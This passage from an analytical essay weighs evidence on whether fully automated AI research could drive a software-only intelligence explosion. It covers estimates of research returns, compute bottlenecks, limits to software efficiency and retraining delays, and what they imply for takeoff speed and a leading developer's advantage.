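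The central estimate of $r_E$ is 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. At that value, doubling cumulative research would make AI systems about 2.1 times as efficient, slightly more than the twofold gain needed for progress to keep its pace. The central estimate of $r_C$ is 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Capability thus seems to be improving much faster than needed to keep that pace, while efficiency is almost exactly at the threshold.

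Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the six inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49 percent of the draws. Only the capability return was above 1 in 37 percent, only the efficiency return in 7 percent, and neither in the remaining 7 percent. The efficiency return was the lower of the two in 80 percent of draws. The median capability return was only 2.01 in the simulation, mainly because the ranges for $k$ and $\sigma$ extend much further below the central values than above them.

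Tadepalli says the 49 percent describes ranges he chose to span the published evidence, not the likelihood of an explosion, and that the data are too noisy to support a precise probability. His finding that the rate of efficiency progress matters most is more robust. Learning its true value would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24 percent. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

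The central value for efficiency progress is a weighted average of four estimates that differ widely. The last column shows what $r_E$ would be if Tadepalli had used each estimate alone.

| What the estimate measures | Weight | Yearly rate | $r_E$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of running openly available models at a fixed score on science questions, after removing hardware gains | 1/2 | 1.17 | 1.4 |
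| Compute for training language models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 0.99 | 1.2 |
| Compute for training image-recognition models to a fixed standard | 1/6 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| Only those improvements in language models that work equally well at any scale | 1/6 | 0.09 | 0.1 |

Three of the four would put $r_E$ a little above 1, and the fourth would rule out an explosion.

The capability estimate also has weaknesses. Tadepalli fits the central value of $k$ to only 15 tasks, which took people between four and 18.5 hours. Using all tasks longer than one hour lowers $k$ to 0.52 and $r_C$ to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold. The assumption that longer tasks are always harder for AI is more doubtful. Choosing the next experiment may take a researcher minutes, but in Anthropic's trial Claude's suggestion beat a well-chosen human step only about 20 percent of the time. If research depends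 on many such short decisions, the time horizon overstates how much of it AI systems can do.

Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments. His running-cost estimate begins in April 2024, but his staff figures begin in late 2022.

His model assumes that some share of tasks always needs people, and he warns that it is unsuited to studying full automation. Its formulas still suggest that if AI systems could do every task, the human bottleneck would disappear and only the efficiency condition would remain, as in the simple model. That condition holds in 56 percent of the draws.

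### Whether the feedback is already strong enough

Cunningham and colleagues start from the present, when people still do part of the work. They ask whether better AI already speeds up research enough for progress to accelerate without more chips or researchers. Their condition is a product of three elasticities:

$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effect of AI capabilities on research} \times \text{effect of software on AI capabilities} > 1$$

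The return to research is the same ratio as *r*. Some researchers set it at 1 because they estimate that software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled every year.

One estimate measures capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many tests of AI ability. The index rises by about 6.5 points when a model's training compute grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7). The estimate assumes that better software has the same effect as more training compute, so doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

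For the product to exceed 1, the effect of capabilities on research must be greater than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15. This means each extra point on the index must raise research productivity by more than about 15 percent. The gains compound, so 4.5 points would roughly double productivity, and research must double with each doubling of software for progress to keep its pace. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one raised its research productivity by that much.

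Nobody has measured this effect directly, so Cunningham and colleagues make a generous estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 16 points lower than Opus 4.8, and the evidence at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that AI makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread evenly over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, well short of 15. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply 2 to 4 percent a point.

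An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight points, each would have been worth about 19 percent, and the condition would already hold. Cunningham and colleagues do not claim this happened, but they think the effect of each point is probably rising. They also cite OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used to run internal coding systems grew a hundredfold in six months. If so, research inputs are now growing much faster than the tripling they assume, which would lower the estimated return to research.

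A second proposed way to estimate the effect of capabilities on research multiplies the value of a one-point gain, expressed as extra AI researchers, by the share of research spending that pays for running AI researchers. Older data on how developers can trade training compute against compute for running models imply that a point is worth roughly 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers. Even at the top of that range, running AI researchers would have to account for about half of all research spending for the estimate to reach the threshold. Developers do not publish that share.

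### Why estimates of yearly progress disagree

Both calculations depend on how fast software efficiency grows, and published central estimates range from about 1.5-fold to 20-fold a year. The table shows how much this rate affects the results when the other inputs stay at their central values.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | $r_E$ in Tadepalli's formula | Research gain per index point that Cunningham and colleagues' condition requires |
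|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.5 | 42% |
| 2.5-fold | 1.1 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 15% |
| 10-fold | 2.7 | 7% |
| 20-fold | 3.5 | 6% |

The 9 percent that Cunningham and colleagues consider generous would already be enough for self-sustaining acceleration if the yearly gain were tenfold. If it were 1.5-fold, self-sustaining acceleration would require AI to become far more useful to researchers than anyone has reported.

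The tenfold figure is Anson Ho's best guess for all training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold. He reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. The central estimates he collected reach about 20-fold a year, with error bars from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

Some researchers pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the compute used to train them fell. Often only a few models qualify, and the resulting estimates can be absurd. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and used about a fifth of the training compute. That would imply a fivefold gain in training efficiency every month, or more than 200-million-fold a year.

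Other researchers fit a statistical model to many systems at once, so their results depend on the model's assumptions. In an earlier paper, Ho and his co-authors assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill showed that dropping this assumption could make estimated growth up to nine times slower. Both methods also miss most of the progress in the training that follows the first long run, because developers publish little about the compute it uses.

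Ho doubts that researchers have interpreted the measured gains correctly. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its V3 model almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold improvement in efficiency. Yet the two models' designs are fairly similar. He considers two explanations for this discrepancy.

The first is better data. Developers used to train on raw web text and now use heavily filtered, specially written or machine-generated material. They also use *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the training compute. But the 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model, so distillation reduces the compute needed for a known ability without showing how to reach a new one. If much of the measured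 progress is of this kind, it is weaker evidence of how fast AI researchers could advance the frontier with a fixed supply of chips. Other data work could suit automation better, since AI systems might build the practice environments in which their successors train.

The second explanation is that most of the measured progress came from applying a few inventions at increasing scale. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older language-model designs with and without later improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design in small training runs and 26 times less in runs thirty times larger. They extrapolated these results to the largest training runs and accounted for a gain in compute efficiency of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. All but a factor of 2.6 came from improvements that help more as training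 runs grow, chiefly the transformer and a better balance between model size and training data.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which algorithms improve AI only while there is enough training compute to use them. If training compute were fixed, even a large improvement in algorithms would soon stop helping. But they point out that growth in compute may have led researchers to methods that need a lot of it, and that researchers might have found other methods if compute had not grown.

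The experiments behind this result are at least five orders of magnitude smaller than the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate, and they don't test better data or later stages of training. Ho adds that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

He concludes that correcting for faster software progress raises *r*, while correcting for dependence on scale lowers it, because earlier studies overstated researchers' contribution. On balance he thinks an explosion is less likely than he did before, and he puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software improvement in a single year at around 15 percent.

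### What the estimates imply for the second premise

The second premise says that returns to research effort are high enough for progress to accelerate even if the stock of chips stays fixed. Most central estimates of *r* are above 1, but they support the premise less than they seem to, because several studies share the same data and nearly all of them cover years in which compute was growing fast. Ho and Whitfill's correction for scarce compute would bring all three of their central estimates below 1. Cunningham and colleagues' finding that today's feedback is too weak does not count against the premise, which concerns research after full automation. Together, the estimates make it about as likely as not that *r* is above 1.

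The size of *r* matters, as well as whether it is above 1. The table below uses the simple growth model and assumes that the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months. It shows how long progress would take to become ten times faster, and how much software would have to improve along the way.

| *r* | Where the value comes from | Time until progress is ten times faster | Software improvement by then |
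|---|---|---|---|
| 1.07 | Tadepalli's efficiency return | 7.6 years | about 2 quadrillion-fold |
| 1.2 | Davidson and Houlden | 3.1 years | 1 million-fold |
| 1.39 | Chan and colleagues' average | 1.9 years | about 4,000-fold |
| 1.89 | Ho and Whitfill, language models | 1.2 years | about 130-fold |

If *r* were 1.07, software would probably reach a physical limit long before progress became ten times faster. An *r* only slightly above 1 formally satisfies the premise but would not produce a fast takeoff.

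It would also do little to widen a lead. In the earlier example, the rival is three months behind, and the leader's software is improving fast enough at full automation to double every three months. With *r* at 1.07, the leader would be 2.0 times as capable as the rival when the rival reached full automation, and 2.3 times as capable a year after the leader itself had reached it. With *r* at 1.39, the ratio would grow from 2.2 to about 9. For the explosion to cause both a fast takeoff and a decisive lead, *r* would have to be well above 1 and stay there while the leader's chips remained fixed.

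## Whether limited computing power would stop the acceleration

The simple growth model assumes that research effort doubles whenever better software lets a developer run twice as many AI researchers. But AI research also needs experiments, which require chips. To test whether a new design trains more efficiently, for example, a researcher has to train models with and without it. If better software increases the number of AI researchers but the number of chips stays fixed, more researchers may have to wait for the same number of test results.

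Developers already spend most of their research compute on experiments and similar work. Using press reports and its own cost estimates, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Epoch AI finds that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, based on the detailed accounts they had to publish when they listed their shares in January 2026.

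AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that a leading developer that has automated its research will use 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for synthetic data and only 5 to 10 percent for running the AI researchers.

### A ceiling on research effort

Economists describe such cases with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of several inputs into an amount of output. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution between its inputs:

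$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

$F$ is research effort, $K$ is compute for experiments and $L$ is research labour, each measured relative to today's amount. The two factors of one half give the inputs equal weight. The elasticity of substitution between $K$ and $L$ is $1/(1-\rho)$, so $\rho = -0.2$ means an elasticity of about 0.83.

If $K$ stays at 1 while $L$ grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ shrinks to zero because $\rho$ is negative, and $F$ approaches $(1/2)^{-5}$, which is 32. Unlimited research labour would therefore speed up research only about 30-fold. The table gives research effort for other values of $\rho$.

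| $\rho$ | Elasticity between compute for experiments and research labour | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4 |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The ceiling depends heavily on $\rho$ and also on the weights. Giving compute a weight of two thirds lowers the ceiling at $\rho = -0.2$ from 32 to about 8. Tadepalli notes that models of AI-driven growth usually put the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67, based on how easily capital and labour replace each other in whole economies. If those values also applied to experimental compute and research labour, the ceiling would be only a factor of two to four.

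Progress can still accelerate a lot under a ceiling on research effort. Suppose that research labour became unlimited on the day of full automation, that software had been doubling every 4.5 months, and that *r* was 1.39. With a 32-fold ceiling, the first month would bring almost 14 months of progress at the old pace and the first year would bring 34, which is a fast takeoff. The second year would bring only about six months of progress, because ideas would keep getting harder to find while research effort stayed constant. With a fourfold ceiling, the first year would bring about 17 months of progress. With a twofold ceiling, it would bring just under 12, no more than a year at the old pace.

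These illustrations, calculated from the two formulas, assume more labour than any developer would have. Chan and colleagues estimate 20 million AI researchers, which is thousands of times the staff of a leading developer. At $\rho = -0.2$, that much labour would speed up research 10- to 15-fold.

The burst in this example comes from the sudden arrival of AI researchers, and the feedback between software and research adds little. At *r* = 1.39, research effort has to rise by about 65 percent with each doubling of software to keep progress at a constant pace. With $\rho = -0.2$, doubling research labour from today's level raises research effort by only about 40 percent, and later doublings add less. So progress would jump and then fade, even though *r* is above 1.

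### What developers' past spending shows

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how the condition for an explosion depends on the elasticity and then tried to measure that elasticity. The table restates their conditions in terms of *r*, where $\gamma$ is the weight on compute.

| Elasticity between compute for experiments and research labour | Condition for a software-only explosion |
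|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* above $1/(1-\gamma)$ |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu find the last condition implausible because, if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out an explosion for practical purposes, but not the kind of burst described above.

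To measure the elasticity, they looked at how developers responded to prices. Between 2014 and 2024 compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. If developers responded by raising compute per researcher more than in proportion, the two inputs replace each other easily. Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, giving 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. They then fitted the equation

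$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \text{constant} + \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{p}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the price of compute. Each company has its own constant. The slope $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between research compute and research labour, and it came out at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. At that value, a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

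Whitfill and Wu next assumed that experiments must grow with the largest models to be informative about them. In that case, research progress may depend on how many experiments researchers can run near the size of the largest training runs, however many chips each one takes. They measured this number as research compute divided by training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs. If a run at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size run, the same chips provide a thousand times as many experiments.

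On this assumption, the equation gains a term for training compute, and the estimated elasticity falls to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that neither input can replace the other at all. The results differ because chips became cheaper relative to researchers, while the cost of experiments near the frontier rose faster than wages.

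There is some reason to prefer the second version. If raw compute were the right input, adding training compute to the equation should have left the estimate unchanged, yet it fell from 2.58 to about zero. But the second version depends more heavily on the weakest data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason. It also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so prices can account only for differences in the number of staff.

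The assumed ratio looks doubtful. Epoch AI's figures for the same company and year imply about nine dollars of other research compute for every dollar spent on final training runs, whereas Whitfill and Wu assume a third of a dollar. The two may be counting different things as training. A constant error would not matter, because the constant in the equation would absorb it, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the ratio has changed since 2014.

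Whitfill and Wu also acknowledge that their staff numbers include people in operations and product teams, that they filled gaps in the wage data from job adverts and salary websites, and that they guessed which chips each company was using. They add that developers' choices may affect prices as well as respond to them. The periods they list for the four companies add up to 25 observations, two fewer than they report.

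They repeated the analysis with different samples and measures, and describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout. The second version's estimates do stay near or below zero, between −0.77 and 0.13. The first version's estimates are between 1.49 and 2.77 in every check but one, where calculating compute prices differently lowered the estimate to 0.89, with a standard error of about 0.1. That is below 1, the threshold that decides whether an explosion is possible, but too close to tell which side the true value is on. With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would put the ceiling above 300-fold, high enough for years of progress in a few months.

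### Correcting the returns to research

Ho and Whitfill assume the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1. A lack of chips then never stops progress, but extra researchers add less without extra experiments. They estimate that a 1 percent increase in compute raises research effort by about 0.67 percent, and a 1 percent increase in labour raises it by about 0.33 percent. They base these figures on compute's share of research spending, which they guess is between 59 and 75 percent. That share equals compute's effect on research only if developers spend efficiently and markets are competitive.

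After full automation only the labour part can grow, so Ho and Whitfill multiply *r* by a third. This lowers their central estimates for the three subfields of AI from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6. The uncorrected *r* would have to be above 3 to pass the threshold, or above 2.4 if compute's share is at the bottom of their range. Only the top of their interval for language models is that high.

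They also estimated *r* from OpenAI's growth since late 2022 instead of from counts of published papers. In natural-log units per year, training efficiency grew at 1.1, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. With compute weighted at two thirds and staff at one third, research inputs grew at 1.15, so *r* was about 0.96 even before the correction and about 0.3 after it.

This calculation is the strongest objection to the second premise because it doesn't require a strict shortage of chips. But it assumes an elasticity of exactly 1, and nobody has shown that AI research has that elasticity. No correction would be needed if the elasticity were 2.58, while any correction would be insufficient if it were near zero.

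### Whether experiments have to be large

Tom Davidson answers the objection in a post that Whitfill and Wu cite as a summary of the debate. He doubts that elasticities from ordinary industries apply well to AI research. Economists estimate them from modest changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas full automation could multiply research labour by thousands. He also expects a large and capable workforce to change how it does research. It could think harder about which experiments to run, test ideas at a smaller scale and learn more from each result. AI researchers could also become better than any human, which data on human staff cannot capture.

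Whitfill and Wu accept that careful design can replace some experiments. In their second model, better software alone does not allow more frontier experiments, because it makes the experiments and the largest training runs more efficient by the same factor. Extrapolating from smaller runs by a fixed factor does not change this. For careful design to loosen the limit, AI researchers would have to keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller runs, which would increase the number of useful experiments without new chips.

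Past trends give Davidson some support. The training compute of notable models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, while one recent estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, is that the world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year. The two figures cover different periods, but together they suggest that a given share of the world's chips can do fewer frontier-sized training runs each year than the year before. If progress depended strictly on the number of such runs, it should have slowed already, and there is little sign that it has.

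How much limited computing power slows progress then depends partly on whether small experiments reveal what will work at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found cases where they do and cases where they don't. Most of the individual improvements tested saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, so a small experiment would have been enough to judge them. But together, all the improvements tested reduced compute use by less than tenfold. Combining several gave a 7.9-fold gain, whereas multiplying their separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold.

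The larger gains came from the transformer and the better balance between model size and training data, both of which help more as training runs grow. The current version of the paper puts the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 3,360-fold, about half the total in an earlier version. It attributes about 350-fold to the transformer and 3.7-fold to the better balance.

A small experiment would have shown that the transformer was better, since its advantage was already several-fold in small training runs. Small experiments were less useful for finding the right balance between model size and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more data. Two years later, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase both equally. Other researchers later traced the mistake partly to the small size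 of the models Kaplan's team had tested. The two recipes perform almost equally well at that size, and the difference appears only in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute would make such improvements harder to discover as well as harder to use.

Their results also cast doubt on the growth rates that researchers use to estimate *r*. In one example, a series of language models all use mixture of experts, a technique in which only part of the model works on each piece of text, and each model is trained with more compute than the last. The models appear to become 63 percent more efficient every year compared with the old pre-transformer design, but they stay twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer. With chips fixed, the 63 percent yearly growth would stop, because it comes from larger training runs and not from new ideas.

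A leader in a software-only explosion would still keep the gains it had already made, since it could keep training at the largest scale its chips allowed. It would lose only the part of measured progress that came from scaling up. Cunningham and colleagues estimate progress at 1.5-fold a year in small runs and 2.5-fold at the frontier. In Tadepalli's formula, the slower rate gives an *r* of 0.5 and the faster rate gives 1.1. Because his model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, its 49 percent share of explosions is probably too high.

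Progress could also stall because AI agents run out of ideas. METR tested how much more progress AI agents make when they can spend more on a small, cheap research problem, speeding up the training of a miniature language model called NanoGPT. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress levelled off at a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at an estimated $2,500 for each 1 percent of speed. The experiments were small, so a lack of compute probably did not hold the agents back, and they seem to have run out of ideas. The result comes from a single run, and better agents may do better. But it weakens the assumption that AI research labour can already replace compute, since extra spending on agents soon achieved almost nothing.

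### Experiments that could settle the question

Outsiders cannot measure how well research labour replaces compute while companies keep their research budgets private. Ho and Whitfill propose giving different researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much software progress each achieves. They also suggest testing how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Testing a method at frontier scale takes as much compute as a frontier training run, so only a handful of organisations could do it.

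Cunningham and colleagues suggest randomly varying research labour as well as compute, though they acknowledge that this would be expensive. Using AI agents instead of people would make it cheaper. Developers could also use an even cheaper method, which is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice both.

In the production function above, the three answers show whether the elasticity is greater or less than 1. Suppose doubling both inputs doubles progress. If the elasticity is 1, the gain from doubling only researchers times the gain from doubling only compute also equals 2. If the product is smaller, the elasticity is below 1 and compute will eventually limit progress.

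But such a survey could detect only an extreme case. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up progress by 41 percent if the elasticity is 1 and by 40 percent if it is 0.83. No manager could tell these apart, yet adding researchers can speed up progress without limit at an elasticity of 1, and by at most 32-fold at 0.83. The difference becomes visible only with far more labour. For example, a hundred times as many researchers would make progress ten times faster at an elasticity of 1 and six times faster at 0.83. A useful experiment would therefore have to give some teams a hundred times as much research labour as others, with the same chips. Hiring that many people is impractical, but developers could use AI agents instead. As agents become capable of whole research projects, developers could run this experiment as part of their normal work and publish the results without revealing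 what the teams discovered.

The survey could still be worth doing, because it would test Whitfill and Wu's second estimate. If the elasticity were close to zero, managers would report that doubling the number of researchers with the same compute would add almost no progress.

### How a compute limit changes the gap

When compute for experiments is the limit, extra AI researchers add nothing, and each developer's research effort depends on how many chips it has. As in the simple model with *r* below 1, a head start then loses its value, but having more chips remains an advantage.

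The table uses the earlier example with a 32-fold ceiling, in which software was doubling every 4.5 months before full automation and *r* is 1.39. The rival reaches full automation three months after the leader and learns nothing from it. In one column the rival has as much compute for experiments as the leader, and in the other it has half as much.

| Months since the leader's full automation | Gap if the rival has equal compute | Gap if the rival has half the compute |
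|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 30 | 30 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| 12 | 1.5 | 3.7 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 3.1 |

The gap peaks at 30 on the day the rival automates its own research. A month later, a rival with equal compute has cut it to about 5, because the rival is now having the same burst of progress while the leader's is fading. The peak is so high only because the example gives the leader unlimited AI researchers on the first day. With a fourfold ceiling, it would be about 3. In both cases, a leader with the same compute as its rival would have the advantage for a few months at most. By contrast, in the earlier example, which had no compute limit and set *r* at 1.5, the gap kept widening until the model broke down.

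The gap between a developer and a rival with half its compute never closes, but settles at about 2.6, which is two raised to the power *r*. If the developer had ten times as much compute as its rival, the gap would settle at about 25. A writer at Epoch AI doubts that ideas spreading from the leaders could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

Every developer's stock of chips changes over several years, so the growth of compute matters more than its starting level. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. If one developer's compute for experiments quadrupled every year while another's tripled, the software gap between them would shift by a factor of about 1.5 a year in favour of the faster-growing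 one. This is much slower than in the accelerating example, where the gap goes from 8 to 64 in two months, but over five years it would compound to a factor of about 7.

A leader can also move chips to research from other uses. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models for customers. Moving all the chips that served customers to research would have raised research compute by about two thirds, but Anthropic would have lost revenue that helps pay for the chips. A leader could gain more by buying or renting compute, since Epoch AI thinks most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI. If chips limit research, a developer that wants to turn a short lead into a lasting one has to obtain that compute before its rivals do, and its success depends as much on money, electricity and chip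 supply as on having automated research first.

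## How fast and how far software progress could run

Software cannot improve forever, although the growth model sets no limit. The argument's third premise is that progress accelerates far enough to matter before it reaches a limit. If the limit is close, *r* can be above 1 without producing a fast takeoff or a wide gap.

The most detailed attempt to work out how far progress would run is Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*. They simulate a developer that has just automated all its research. It has a fixed stock of chips and never pauses so that people can check safety, legal risk or their own understanding of the work. Each doubling of software takes

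$$2^{\,p\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)}$$

times as long as the last. Here $p$ is the number of times the pace of progress doubles when the developer doubles the number of AI researchers working in parallel. A "doubling of software" is any improvement as useful as running twice as many AI researchers. To represent the limit, Davidson and Houlden subtract the same amount from *r* after every doubling, so that *r* reaches zero when software can improve no further.

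| Input | Low | Middle | High | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress from full automation | 2 | 8 | 32 | Surveys of AI researchers and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research effort, *r* | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | Measured progress in image recognition, with five adjustments |
| Distance to the limits of software, in factors of ten | 6 | 11 | 16 | A comparison with human learning, plus guesses |
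| Gain from parallel labour, $p$ | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | Assumptions about duplicated work and labour's share of progress |

### Where the inputs come from

Davidson and Houlden define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times faster, which gives the developer 900 times as much research labour. In a survey they use, five AI researchers estimated that this would speed up overall AI progress by 2-fold to 20-fold, with an average of about 5-fold. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so they convert that average into a 10-fold speed-up of software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of speed-up separately, their answers were equivalent to 28-fold for software. The economic model gives 15-fold. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower middle value, 8-fold, because weaker AI systems will already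 have made the easiest improvements by the time automation is complete.

Their *r* starts from a measured value of 1.4 for image recognition. They double it because more efficient training also yields more capable systems, and raise it to about 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers could no longer find easy improvements at each new scale of hardware. Subtracting 0.5 for the progress that developers will make before full automation gives 1.2. Image-recognition data support the starting value and the hardware correction, but most of the rest is judgement.

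To estimate the limits of software, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs about $10^{24}$ operations while learning over a lifetime, and assume that training the first fully automated researcher will take about $10^{28}$. That leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain, give or take a factor of 100, before AI learns as efficiently as people do. They then guess how much better than the brain an ideal learner could be. For example, the brain has about $10^{14}$ connections but takes in only about a billion pieces of data in 30 years. If the best balance between model size and data in language models also applied to brains, a learner with more data could match a person using tens of thousands of times less computation. Better teaching material, better learning rules and easier coordination would add more. The guesses total between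 4 and 14 factors of ten beyond the brain, but Davidson and Houlden cut the upper figure to 10 because it seemed extremely high and some gains might overlap.

Nobody has seen improvements on this scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the compute needed to match GPT-2, measured by how well a model predicts text, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is a little under three factors of ten in seven years. The lowest value in the simulation is six factors of ten.

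Because of its value of $p$, this model accelerates much more slowly than the forecast by Chan and colleagues. In that forecast, progress becomes ten times faster after eight and a half doublings of software. With the same *r* but a $p$ of 0.3, it would take about 39 doublings.

### The results and the objection to them

Davidson and Houlden drew many combinations of the four inputs and estimated about a 60 percent chance that an explosion would bring more than three years of AI progress in under a year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would bring more than ten. Both estimates are conditional on full automation. A year of progress means a year at the recent pace, from chips and software combined.

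The last column of the table below gives the chance that the initial speed-up would be enough on its own if progress then stayed at that speed. It leaves out the feedback and the limits, and it is calculated from their inputs rather than being one of their results.

| Progress achieved | Time it takes | Davidson and Houlden's simulation | Initial speed-up alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years or more | 1 year | 57% | 60% |
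| 10 years or more | 1 year | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years or more | 4 months | 41% | 21% |
| 10 years or more | 4 months | 12% | 0% |

Over a year, the feedback changes almost nothing, because some simulated explosions speed up while others fade, and these effects roughly cancel out. Feedback matters more over four months, where it doubles the chance of three years' progress and accounts for the entire chance of ten years' progress. So the well-known 60 percent figure depends mostly on the estimate of how much faster research would go on the day of full automation, and a fast takeoff in this model does not require self-sustaining acceleration.

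A critic objected that the study's formal model hides how little evidence supports its inputs, some of which are guesses by five laboratory employees. The critic also asked why better data should improve learning by at most 300-fold, rather than 3,000-fold or 3-million-fold. One author replied that the model is only four lines long, and that writing it down lets others see the assumptions and replace them. The author accepted that the guesses about the limits of software are especially shaky. A fair range would be much wider and put more weight on extreme explosions.

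The critic is right about the limits. A wider range would also have to include limits much closer than six factors of ten. Davidson and Houlden cite Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, who doubt that a software-only explosion would last for more than one factor of ten. But the 60 percent figure depends less on the limits than on the initial speed-up, so the spread in the five researchers' answers is the more serious problem. If the true speed-up were 2-fold and progress stayed at that pace, a year would bring only one year of progress.

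### Steps that more researchers cannot shorten

Training a leading AI system from scratch takes about three months, so if AI researchers improve software quickly, they may have to wait for a training run before they can use their discoveries. A developer can reduce the wait by using its efficiency gains to shorten the run rather than to train a better system. But on a fixed stock of chips, cutting a 100-day run to ten days uses up a tenfold gain in efficiency.

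Davidson and Houlden tested the effect of training time by assuming that training runs must become half as long each time the pace of progress doubles. In a typical explosion in their model, this raises the number of software doublings needed to double the pace from about five to six. The results barely change, with a 57 percent chance of three years' progress in one year and a 19 percent chance of ten years' progress. But they include the initial training time in the initial speed-up rather than modeling it separately.

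An earlier, rough research note from Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), gives a longer delay, though progress still accelerates. It estimates that if the first training run lasts 100 days, the explosion takes about three times as long as it would without retraining, and more than ten months unless the other inputs are very extreme. If the first run lasts 30 days, the explosion takes about twice as long, and usually more than seven months. These results are hard to reconcile with a 41 percent chance of three years' progress in four months, since a developer starting with 100-day runs would finish only one new system in that time.

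Eth and Davidson think that developers could work around the delay by repeatedly improving the same underlying model through post-training, the shorter stages of training that follow the main run. Developers could also improve the programs through which the model uses tools. Davidson and Houlden point out that OpenAI used post-training to build o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. But they also think that returns might diminish sharply if the underlying model never changes.

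Ord is more doubtful. Rewriting the program around a model can take seconds, designing a better main training run takes months, and replacing the machines that print chips takes decades. The fastest cycle changes only a small part of what makes a system good at AI research, so an agent that kept redesigning its own program would probably improve somewhat and then stop until someone changed the model.

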